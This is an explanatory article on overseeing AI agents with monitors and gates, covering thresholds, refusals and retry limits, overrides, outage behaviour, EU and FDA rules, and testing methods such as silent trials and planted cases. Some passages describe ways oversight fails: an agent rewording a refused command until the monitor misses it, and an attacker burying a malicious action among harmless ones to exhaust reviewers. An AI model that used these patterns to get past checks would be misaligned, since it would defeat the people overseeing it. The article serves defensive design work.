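**Payment.** A person reviewing a payment may know that the goods never arrived or that the supplier has changed banks. But people asked to approve every payment would soon approve carelessly, so the company should require review only above a set amount. Suppose a review costs $2 of someone's time and catches half of all wrong payments, and the company never recovers the money from the rest. If one in 1,000 payments to established suppliers is wrong, a review saves more than it costs, on average, for payments above $4,000. For new payees, with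 one payment in 50 wrong, that threshold falls to $200. The company should also limit the daily total, since an agent could otherwise make a hundred payments just below the threshold.

**Drug order.** Wrongly blocking an order can injure the patient, as the warfarin trial showed, and the clinician often has information that isn't in the record. A soft stop makes the clinician consider the objection but lets them override it. Hard stops are better kept for drugs that are almost never right for the particular patient, and for missing steps that the clinician can complete at once, such as a blood test.

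**Disputed factual claim.** Suppose an AI assistant's briefing states how many jobs a higher minimum wage would cost, and the monitor flags the figure because economists disagree about it. Nobody can say how often such flags are right, so there is no sound basis for a gate. Blocking the claim would replace the assistant's judgment with the monitor's, whereas a note listing the main estimates lets the reader judge. Invented citations can be gated, because software can check whether a source exists and send the draft back if it doesn't. A disputed drug dose warrants a soft stop, because someone may act on it before a correction appears.

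A user may have a good reason to upload confidential data, such as sending a contract to an outside lawyer. But the data may concern customers or patients who would suffer from a leak, so the user's consent isn't enough. With a list of approved destinations, the contract would go through without a prompt, and the owner would decide only unusual cases.

### What makes a refusal tolerable

#### A reason and a safe alternative

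A refusal should state which fact triggered it and what the agent could do instead. An agent that receives only "Blocked by policy" doesn't know what to change, but it can still finish the task if the message is "This would overwrite a report that the user did not ask to replace; save under another name."

*OSGuard* (June 2026) tested refusals with feedback on 45 computer tasks. It altered each task so that an easy shortcut would cause damage, but left a safe way to finish. In one task, the user asks the agent to export a document as a PDF and keep the file name, but a PDF with that name already exists. After a refusal with a reason, the agent could make up to two more proposals before the run ended.

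| Outcome | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Finished safely | 28 tasks | 28 tasks |
| Finished, but caused damage | 17 tasks | 15 tasks |
| Ended after repeated refusals | – | 2 tasks |

The guardrail turned one harmful run into a safe one and halted another, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it. Feedback therefore corrected at most one of the 17 harmful runs. So few changes could easily be due to chance.

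The experiment doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because no group received refusals without them. Detection seems to have been the bigger problem, since the guardrail can't explain a danger it hasn't detected. It classified about 80% of actions correctly in a separate test but did much worse on actions from altered tasks like these. Clear feedback is easy to add and worth including, but a company shouldn't count on it to keep many tasks from failing until it has measured the effect.

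#### A limit on retries

An agent that keeps rewording a refused command may eventually get it past the monitor. If the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. The real figures are probably lower because similar commands tend to get similar verdicts, but a limit on attempts is still necessary.

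The limit should apply to the agent's goal and not to the exact command. Otherwise, an agent that has failed to delete a table with one command could start a new count with another. After reaching the limit, the agent should leave its work in a stable state and tell the user what it was trying to do.

#### Overrides and who may use them

The agent should never be able to lift a refusal. If a mistake would mainly damage the user's own work, the user can be allowed to lift it. If it would harm other people, the decision should go to someone responsible for protecting them, such as the database's owner, a pharmacist or a privacy officer. That person needs to examine the evidence independently, because in Skitka's study, pairs of students watching the same instruments did no better than students working alone.

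An override should cover one action, expire soon and leave a record of who used it and why. If it creates a standing permission, one hurried decision can remove the check for months.

A hard stop also requires someone to be available to lift it, which is a problem if a server fails at three in the morning and the database's owner is asleep. One solution is "break-glass" access, which lets a user proceed at once but alerts others and leads to a review afterwards. This makes sense when a delay could be as harmful as a mistake, as in a hospital. It is a poor choice for uploads of confidential data, because a later review can't bring the data back.

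#### A path for appeal

An override lets one blocked action through but leaves the rule in place, and the rule may be wrong. If a gate blocks the finance team's upload to the company's auditor every Friday, the team needs a named person who can change the rule and a deadline for an answer, so that it doesn't have to get an override every week.

A refusal can harm someone who isn't using the software. If a gate stops a payment to a supplier, the supplier won't see the refusal on screen, so the company should tell the supplier about the delay and how to challenge it.

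### When the monitor is down

A gate fails open if it lets actions proceed unchecked while the monitor is down. It fails closed if it holds them until the monitor is back.

In the million-action example, agents take about 1,400 actions an hour. If the gate fails open during a one-hour outage, it lets through an average of 0.12 harmful actions that the monitor would have caught. If it fails closed, it holds up about 1,400 harmless actions. Failing closed is therefore better only if a harmful action is more than about 12,000 times as bad as holding up a harmless one. When the monitor is working and nobody else is checking, blocking flagged actions is worthwhile once a harmful action is more than about 48 times as bad. The threshold is 250 times higher during an outage because a gate that fails closed stops every harmless action instead of 0.4% of them.

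The calculation changes for actions that are more often harmful. If one production deletion in 100 is harmful, failing closed is worthwhile at a ratio of about 120. The company should therefore decide separately for each kind of action. Production deletions and confidential uploads should usually wait, while file edits can continue. Most payments can wait an hour, though payroll on the last day of the month may not. A hospital can't stop prescribing when its software is down, so drug orders should go ahead with a pharmacist checking them.

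People can take over only part of the monitor's work during an outage. At eight seconds per action, checking all 1,400 actions from one hour would take a person about three hours. Checking only the riskiest 5% would take about nine minutes.

Sometimes a monitor is running but returns no verdict. Claude Code's gate blocks the action when this happens. Yang and colleagues found that blocking in these cases can sharply increase wrongful blocks. A company whose gate fails closed in this way should count missing verdicts separately from decisions to block, or it may mistake a broken monitor for a strict one.

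An advisory monitor whose warnings don't hold the action always fails open, meaning that actions continue when the monitor stops working. People may not notice, because an empty alert panel looks the same whether the monitor has found nothing or has crashed. The panel should show the time of the last check and display a clear message if the checks stop.

### Who should have the final say

Few people dispute that humans should be able to stop an AI agent. The Singapore Consensus calls for people to be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent at any point, without the agent being able to interfere. It is harder to decide whether a person should also be able to force through an action that a gate has refused.

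One side wants a person to be able to override every block. Designers can't foresee every emergency, and a monitor may lack the one fact that makes an action right. It also seems unfair to hold a doctor accountable for a patient while software makes the final decision about treatment. Blocks without an override give great power to whoever writes the rules, who may be a vendor that the affected people have never dealt with.

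Others want software to refuse some actions whatever the user says. A gate that the user can override gives little protection when the user is tired, deceived or malicious. These actions may also harm people who never agreed to the risk, such as patients whose records an agent is about to publish. Some products already have such limits. According to the Singapore Consensus, OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, declines certain high-risk tasks entirely.

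The disagreement depends partly on how often overrides are right. A correct override saves the cost of a wrongful stop, B, and a mistaken one causes the loss from a harmful action, L. Allowing overrides therefore reduces the total loss only if

share of overrides that are right > L / (L + B)

If a harmful action and a wrongful stop are equally bad, as they may be for some drug orders, a warning is better than a block only when more than half of the overrides are right. Overrides of drug allergy alerts would meet that standard, since hospital reviewers judged most of them appropriate. If a harmful action is 48 times as bad as a wrongful stop, 98% of overrides have to be right. If it is 10,000 times as bad, 99.99% have to be right, and no group of users is likely to be that reliable.

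Supporters of a universal override can reply that B varies. A gate that normally causes a short delay might one day prevent an engineer from restoring a hospital's records during an emergency. Averaging B hides such cases, where an override matters most.

Giving the override to a second person answers much of this objection. A tired or deceived user can't force the action through alone, but someone can still respond to an emergency. For most company systems, this is better than either a universal user override or an absolute block.

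The remaining disagreement is about actions that nobody should be able to approve on the spot, such as helping a stranger make a biological weapon. The wrong person could use any override, and a single mistake could be catastrophic. But a complete ban would also stop legitimate vaccine research. A provider can instead vet researchers in advance and give them separate access, so that people decide after a careful review rather than during an urgent request. People still have the final say, but it belongs to those who set the rules rather than to the user.

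### What the law asks

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text of its rule on human oversight, which applies only to high-risk systems. Oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can, where appropriate and proportionate:

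- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it;
- stop it with a button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

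These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in listed areas, such as education and the justice system, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed both dates, partly because the technical standards were late. By October, the standards bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, so a company designing its oversight now has little official detail to follow.

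Many coding agents may fall outside Article 14. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. They also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

How the article affects a gate seems to depend on which system is high-risk. If the agent is, a gate that stops its actions fits the article's purpose, and the text doesn't clearly require that users be able to force an action through. If the monitor is, the people overseeing it may need to be able to override its refusals, because a refusal is one of its outputs. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" leave room for argument in both cases.

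The duty to make people aware of automation bias may achieve little, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions cannot prevent the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticizes the law for focusing on providers and neglecting the design and working conditions that help cause the bias. A provider can warn about overreliance in the manual, but the employer decides how many cases a reviewer sees each day.

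#### The FDA's rules for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software that advises clinicians. A device may need the agency's clearance or approval before it goes on sale. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued in January, explains which software escapes these rules. It has to meet four conditions:

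1. It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as X-rays or heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely mainly on the software.

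For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in tests. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the reasons for its recommendation. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for a tool that estimates a patient's long-term risk of heart problems and meets the other conditions, but it still oversees a tool that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained exactly when a decision counts as time-critical.

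#### Why these rules can favor advice

The FDA's conditions give software makers a reason to choose warnings. The agency lists drug interaction notices among the functions that can meet the third condition. A hard stop on the same pair of drugs would be harder to describe as leaving the decision to the professional. A company that wants to avoid device regulation may therefore sell a warning even if a block would prevent more harm. This bias may often be helpful for drug orders, because hard stops have caused delays.

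Urgent software that leaves no time to review a warning doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if it only advises. Its maker therefore gains less by avoiding a block.

Article 14 can also make advice look legally safer than blocking. A company can easily show that a person can override a side note or answer a prompt, but if nobody on site can lift a refusal, it may have to explain why that is proportionate.

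#### Green's objection

Both sets of rules depend on people being able to check what software recommends. In 2022 the legal and technology scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. People often fail to recognize bad recommendations, and when they override an algorithm, they may make the decision worse.

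Green also objects that the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can defend a poor algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, and then blame the official when something goes wrong. The requirement may therefore make a harmful system easier to adopt without making it safer.

Green proposes that institutions take more of the responsibility. An agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the proposal, and the agency should need democratic approval before going ahead.

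The objection is strongest when oversight means approving one recommendation after another. It is weaker against a stop button, because a person can notice that an agent is out of control without being able to judge each decision. Green's cases also come from government, where algorithms may influence who receives benefits or goes to jail. A private company's coding agent doesn't need a public vote, but the company can adopt the same burden of proof. It should have evidence that its own reviewers stop harmful actions when they see them before it counts an approval prompt as a safeguard.

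## Testing the pipeline before and after launch

A company can collect much of this evidence before its monitor affects anyone. It can run the monitor silently, label a sample of actions, set the thresholds, compare responses in a randomised trial, launch in stages, and then review the alerts regularly. Medical AI follows a similar sequence. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places silent running after tests on past records and before any study in which clinicians see the predictions.

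### Running the monitor silently

In a silent run, also called shadow mode, the monitor evaluates real actions as they happen, but nobody sees its verdicts and it doesn't block anything. The company records how many flags the monitor would have raised each day, which teams and kinds of action they concerned, how long each verdict took, and how often the monitor failed to return one.

A monitor that did well on old data can fail badly at this stage. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have a blockage. On past records its AUC was 0.90, meaning it gave a random infant with a blockage a higher score than a random infant without one 90% of the time. On live patients the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. The live patients differed from the earlier ones in age and in which kidney was affected, and their images came in a different format. After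 the developers corrected for this, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live patients.

A monitor for agents could fail in the same way if the live feed cuts long commands short or leaves out the user's request. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running models inside medical record systems, adds that silent running can expose a badly chosen test set. For example, if a company tested its monitor only on deletions that later drew complaints, it chose its test cases using information that no monitor has when a command arrives.

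Silent trials have no standard pass mark. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review that found huge variation in how researchers run these trials and what they measure. A company should therefore write down its own limits before the trial starts, such as at most 250 flags a day and a verdict on at least 99.9% of actions. The trial should last long enough to include busy periods like the end of a financial quarter.

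Someone also has to decide in advance which alerts from a silent monitor should be passed on to a person. At Penda Health, the hidden checks had raised several red alerts about a patient who died. If a silent monitor detects that an agent is about to delete the only copy of a table, a named person should get a call, even if that makes the data slightly less reliable.

A silent run can't measure the heed rate, because nobody receives a flag. It also can't show whether an agent would stop after one refusal or try ten other commands, because the gate doesn't refuse anything during the run.

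### Labelling a sample

People then judge a sample of the recorded actions without seeing the monitor's verdicts. At least two people should label each action separately, because they will disagree about what counts as harmful.

Turan simulated three reviewers: one cautious, one pragmatic and one compliance-minded. Each sorted the same 125 agent actions into safe, needing approval, or never to run. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe and the cautious one 45. A monitor that flagged all 125 would have had a precision of 30% by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and 64% by the cautious reviewer's.

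Turan summarises the agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for three or more reviewers:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of labels that match, averaged over all the actions. Chance agreement is the share that would match if the reviewers assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 when reviewers always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

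The three simulated reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.52. If they used the three labels equally often, they would agree 33% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 68% of actions, on average.

The correction for chance matters most when harm is rare. Two people who each label a random 1% of actions harmful will agree on 98% of actions, but their kappa will be zero.

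A single kappa doesn't show which reviewers disagree with each other. Turan also compared the reviewers in pairs. The cautious and compliance-minded reviewers had a kappa of 0.71, but the pragmatic reviewer had only 0.42 with the cautious one and 0.47 with the compliance-minded one, so most of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. In a company, the people who label should discuss the actions they disagree on and write down the missing rule, such as whether an agent may delete another team's old files. If they still disagree, the company should report the monitor's precision as a range.

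These reviewers were simulated and most of the actions were hard cases, so people labelling ordinary traffic may get a quite different kappa.

#### Looking for missed harm

Labelling flagged actions gives the precision. Estimating recall is much harder, because the missed harmful actions are scattered among the unflagged ones. In the million-action example, 17 harmful actions go unflagged among about 996,000 others. A random 5% audit covers about 50,000 actions and would include 0.85 of the 17 on average. Reviewing them at eight seconds each takes 110 hours, and there is a 42% chance that none of the 17 will be in the sample.

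Finding no harmful actions in the audit would also prove little. Even if the monitor had missed 58, the audit would still have had a 5% chance of containing none of them. With 83 caught, recall could therefore be anywhere from 59% to 100%.

Reviewers can find missed harm more efficiently by checking actions that scored just below the threshold. On the bell-curve model used earlier to compare thresholds, about 14 of the 17 missed actions are among the 36,000 unflagged actions that scored closest to the threshold. Checking all of those takes less time than the random audit and should find most of the missed harm. But this works only if the harmful actions scored near the threshold. A kind of harm that the monitor can't detect will get a low score, so a smaller random sample is still worthwhile.

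The company also needs planted cases, which are harmful actions that it writes and feeds to the monitor. If the monitor flags 83% of 200 planted actions, the 95% margin of error is about five percentage points, far smaller than is possible with the audit. The result applies only to the kinds of harm that someone thought to plant. Real incidents and near misses are good models for these cases, and someone other than the monitor's developers should write some of them.

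### Setting the thresholds

Once the actions are labeled, the company can calculate the total penalty for mistakes at each threshold. Turan did this with a penalty of 1 for sending a safe action to a person, 5 for letting through an action that needed approval, and 50 for letting through one that should never run. When Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored the actions, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send nearly all of them to a person. When the larger Claude Sonnet scored them, a few actions could safely run without review. A threshold chosen for one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

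That calculation assumes the reviewer never makes mistakes, so it favors sending too many actions to people. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to exhaust the reviewer. When the policy escalated 88% of harmless actions, 50 harmless actions gave the malicious one a 40% chance of approval. When it escalated 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100. The fatigue curve is an assumption, but an ordinary busy day could overload a reviewer in the same way. The company should therefore apply its proposed threshold to the busiest day of the silent run and count the flags.

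It should also hold back part of the labelled sample until the end, because the threshold that did best on one set of actions probably did so partly by luck and will usually do slightly worse on new ones.

### Comparing responses in a randomised trial

The next step is to randomly assign teams to different responses, such as a warning or a gate. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning single actions because it avoids the mixing of formats that may have distorted Vanderbilt's suicide-screening trial.

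In the trial, the company should count the harm that still occurs, the harmless work that the gate stops, the time people lose, and the tasks they abandon or finish by hand, rather than the number of blocks. When it compares results, it should keep users who switch the gate off in the gate group. Otherwise the gate will look better than it is, because the results will leave out the people it annoyed most.

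A company that can't randomise can use the silent run as a baseline. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* (Boettcher, Shallal and colleagues, 2026) studied an alert for antibiotic orders that don't follow the guidelines for sinus infections. The alert triggered silently 3,137 times over four months of 2024, and 3,037 times during the same months of 2025, when doctors could see it. The share of patients who received the recommended treatment rose from 7% to 30%.

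Using the same months removes some seasonal effects. Boettcher and colleagues also tracked the use of supportive treatments such as nasal sprays, which the alert should not affect, and found no clear change (66% and 71%). This makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. A company could similarly check whether mistakes also fell among actions its monitor doesn't cover.

For alerts that appear only above a certain score, *DEPLOYR* suggests another method, which is to compare cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. These cases should be nearly alike except for the alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably the alert's effect. The method needs many cases close to the threshold, and it doesn't measure the alert's effect on the most obvious dangers, which score far above the threshold.

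#### Measuring the heed rate

The million-action example has only about four correct flags a day, so measuring the heed rate also requires planted cases. This time the harmful action goes to a person with the monitor's warning attached, and software prevents the action from running even if the person approves it.

Suppose people stop 13.6% of 200 planted actions, the same share as in Anthropic's test with 1,053 people. The 95% margin of error is:

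1.96 × √(0.136 × 0.864 / 200) ≈ 0.048

The true heed rate is therefore probably between 9% and 18%. That is precise enough to show that the warnings are failing, but not to show whether a new screen design has raised the rate from 13.6% to 17%. With 50 planted actions, the margin would be nearly 10 points. If ten engineers shared the 200 actions, each would see 20, and the margin for one engineer would be about 15 points, which is too wide for a manager to rank people by the results. The formula also assumes that responses are independent, so the real margin is wider when a few engineers answer all the cases.

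#### How planted cases change attention

Airports have long used planted cases because people miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when trained to find them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did. Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. Screeners see threats more often and get feedback, and managers learn who needs more training.

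The inserted images don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at a European airport detected 88% of them. But when 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, they judged about a third to have a visible fault or show an unrealistic scenario. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for bags. Screeners interviewed beforehand had mentioned unrealistic images of guns lying on top of small purses. The 88% may overstate how many real weapons the screeners would find, and some screeners may learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. An engineer could likewise spot a planted deletion because it names a table that doesn't exist.

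Realistic cases can also distort the result by making people more suspicious of everything. Chen and Howe describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues with 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags, half of them with targets, and gave feedback during the bursts. Viewers then missed rare targets no more often than common ones, but they also raised more false alarms. A later experiment tested newly trained airport officers, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that their improvement lasted into the next set of bags, when threats were rare again.

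In their own experiments, Chen and Howe used planted images to raise the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%, and told the volunteers they were doing so. They compared this with having two people view each image. In the more realistic experiment, planted images increased both correct detections and false alarms, but barely changed people's ability to tell targets from other images. In the other experiment, viewers took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, up from 13.5. Two studies of professionals found that bursts improved their ability to tell targets from other images, so the effect seems to depend on the task. The effect also fades within a few dozen images.

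A company that plants many cases in a test may measure a higher heed rate than people achieve on an ordinary day. Adding 200 planted cases to one month's 4,083 flags would raise the share of correct flags from 2% to 6.6%, while spreading them over ten months would raise it only to 2.5%. The company should also plant harmless actions that the monitor flags, since people who simply refuse more of everything will stop more of those too. Bursts of planted cases with feedback are better kept for training, on days that don't count towards the measurement.

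### Launching in stages

The company can start with one team, or with actions that are easy to reverse, and expand only if the results stay within its written limits. Someone on duty needs the authority to turn the new response off.

A small first stage mainly tests for wrongful stops, delays and crashes. With 1% of the traffic in the million-action example, a month produces about 40 false flags but only one harmful action. Zhu and Cai similarly point out that one successful run can provide little evidence about rare failures. A quiet first month is a reason to continue to the next stage, but not to stop planting cases.

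Later changes need the same testing. *Effect of knowledgebase transition of a clinical decision support system* describes an emergency department that replaced the drug database behind its alerts. The new database covered fewer drugs and lacked two of the old alert types, yet doctors received more alerts and overrode a larger share of them. A company that changes its monitor, or the model that runs its agents, can let the old version keep making decisions while the new one runs silently beside it.

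#### Figures with more than one explanation

After launch, the company will have a dashboard full of numbers, most of which can mean opposite things.

| Figure | One explanation | Another explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High override rate | The alerts are poor | People dismiss good alerts | A labelled sample of overrides |
| High approval rate | Nearly all the actions are safe | People click by reflex | Planted harmful actions |
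| Low block count | Agents rarely attempt harm | The monitor misses it | Planted actions, and an audit just below the threshold |
| Sudden fall in alerts | Agents have improved | The monitor's data feed is broken | Missing verdicts, and a replay of known cases |
| Rising acceptance rate | People pay more attention | The company removed alerts that people always rejected | The number of correct alerts that people heed |

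Even the people with the highest override rates may be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 drug interaction alerts overridden by the 62 primary care providers who overrode the most, and judged 68% of the overrides appropriate. A manager who disciplined those providers for their override rate alone would often have punished good decisions.

Alert counts can change without any change in user behavior. *A Closer Look at the "Right" Format for Clinical Decision Support* describes an alert whose weekly count rose from 12,872 to 42,527 after a redesign, but users still clicked its link 0.67 times per patient.

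### Reviewing and retiring alerts

A few alerts usually cause much of the trouble. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of 1,500 interruptive alerts at one hospital accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Overrides of three of those 11 rose sharply during the six months studied, which can be a sign that an alert is malfunctioning.

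Several hospitals have systematically reviewed and removed alerts. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Knight, Maygers and colleagues, 2019) is a study of Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, which kept its warnings about severe drug interactions and switched off the intermediate ones. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a Vanderbilt programme in which volunteers reviewed 84 of the hospital's 419 alerts and competed for prizes. Sponsors or committees decided on the changes the volunteers proposed.

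St. Jude Children's Research Hospital removed unnecessary alerts and linked others to laboratory results, according to The People's Pharmacy. *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015) describes a similar effort at another children's hospital. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* summarises a randomised trial in nine intensive care units in which the software warned only about high-risk drug combinations.

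| Programme | Change in alerts | Safety result |
|---|---|---|
| Johns Hopkins Bayview | Orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0% | Study measured acceptance, not harm |
| Vanderbilt | Weekly alerts fell from 488,425 to about 413,000 | Evaluation counted alerts, not harm |
| St. Jude | 40% fewer interaction alerts | Two safety events, with no earlier period for comparison |
| Simpao and colleagues | Fewer alerts and overrides | No serious safety events |
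| Nine intensive care units | Alerts only for high-risk combinations | Patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations |

Only the intensive care trial gives good evidence that removing alerts made care safer, and it counted risky prescriptions rather than injuries. At Bayview, the share of alerts that clinicians accepted rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, but the number of orders they cancelled after an alert fell from 3,249 to 2,884. Among orders with a single alert, acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell from 21.4% to 17.9%, although the hospital had hoped that clinicians would pay more attention to the remaining alerts.

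A report of no serious safety events is also weaker evidence than it sounds. *The impact of drug-drug interaction alerts on drug-drug interactions and patient harms* found that 0.5% of potential interactions at five Australian hospitals harmed a patient. At that rate, about five of every 1,000 average interactions would cause harm. Bayview's clinicians had accepted only 2.1% of single interaction alerts, so warnings would have prevented about 0.1 of those five harms. A hospital would therefore almost never see the effect of removing the warnings. The same estimate also suggests that the warnings had been preventing very little harm.

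#### Deciding how much extra harm to accept

A trial in Melbourne shows a more careful way to withdraw alarms. *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) studied alarms that sound when a patient at risk of falling gets out of a bed or chair. Before the trial, a committee of managers and clinicians decided that the alarms justified their cost only if they prevented at least two falls per 1,000 occupied bed days. The researchers used that figure as the largest increase in falls they would accept, and checked every month whether any group had exceeded it.

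Eighteen wards then changed their usual practice two at a time, in random order. Some had to use alarms for fewer than 3% of patients and the rest for none. On the wards that reduced their use, the estimated increase was 0.22 falls per 1,000 bed days, and the upper confidence limit just met the standard at 2.00. On the wards that were supposed to stop completely, the estimate was 0.90 and the limit 3.68, so an unacceptable increase remained possible.

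Neither increase was statistically significant, and less careful researchers might have declared both changes safe. Compliance was also poor. The wards assigned to use no alarms met that target in only 29 of 45 monthly records, so the trial provides less evidence about complete removal than it was designed to.

A company can copy this procedure by deciding how many extra harmful actions it would accept in return for fewer alerts. It can also return a rule to silent running instead of deleting it. The log will then show what the rule would have flagged, and the company can restore the rule if some of those actions turn out to be harmful. Each rule should have an owner and a review date, or nobody will have a reason to look at it again.

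### Changing the response

A warning should probably become a block when people agree with it but fail to act on it in time. Suppose engineers who later review a sample of flagged deletions without time pressure say that 95% should not have run, yet they stopped only 20% of them at the time. The monitor's flags are accurate, but the warnings don't prevent most of the bad deletions. A block also makes sense if engineers heed nearly every flag, because then their review adds little besides delay. In both cases, someone should first examine the few flags that people rejected, since a block will need a way to let such actions through.

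Pharmacies have made a change of this kind to a drug interaction alert that pharmacists could easily bypass. Drug Formulary Review's *CDIX program makes alerts more meaningful* describes the new system, which intercepted critical combinations before the pharmacy dispensed them and required the pharmacist to respond. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts* gives results for what appears to be the same programme. Pharmacies dispensed the targeted combinations in 14.7 of every 10,000 prescriptions, down from 21.3 in the month before. This was a before-and-after comparison, and pharmacies still dispensed the combinations at about two-thirds of the earlier rate, in some cases probably for good reasons.

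The strongest reason to turn a block into a warning is a fall in the block's precision. At 50% precision, a block breaks even if a harmful action is as bad as a wrongful stop, but at 5% the harmful action has to be 19 times as bad. Other signs are that owners lift most of the refusals that reach them, or that users finish the blocked work by hand, where it can't be monitored. Even a few delays that hurt someone deserve attention, as in the warfarin trial. The block may also be unnecessary now that the company keeps deleted tables for 30 days.

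A new block mostly causes delays, which people complain about within hours, but a warning that replaces a block can let harm through without anyone noticing. Before removing a block, the company should therefore use planted cases to test whether people heed the warning. If people stop only 13.6% of the planted cases, a narrower block is likely to be better than a warning.
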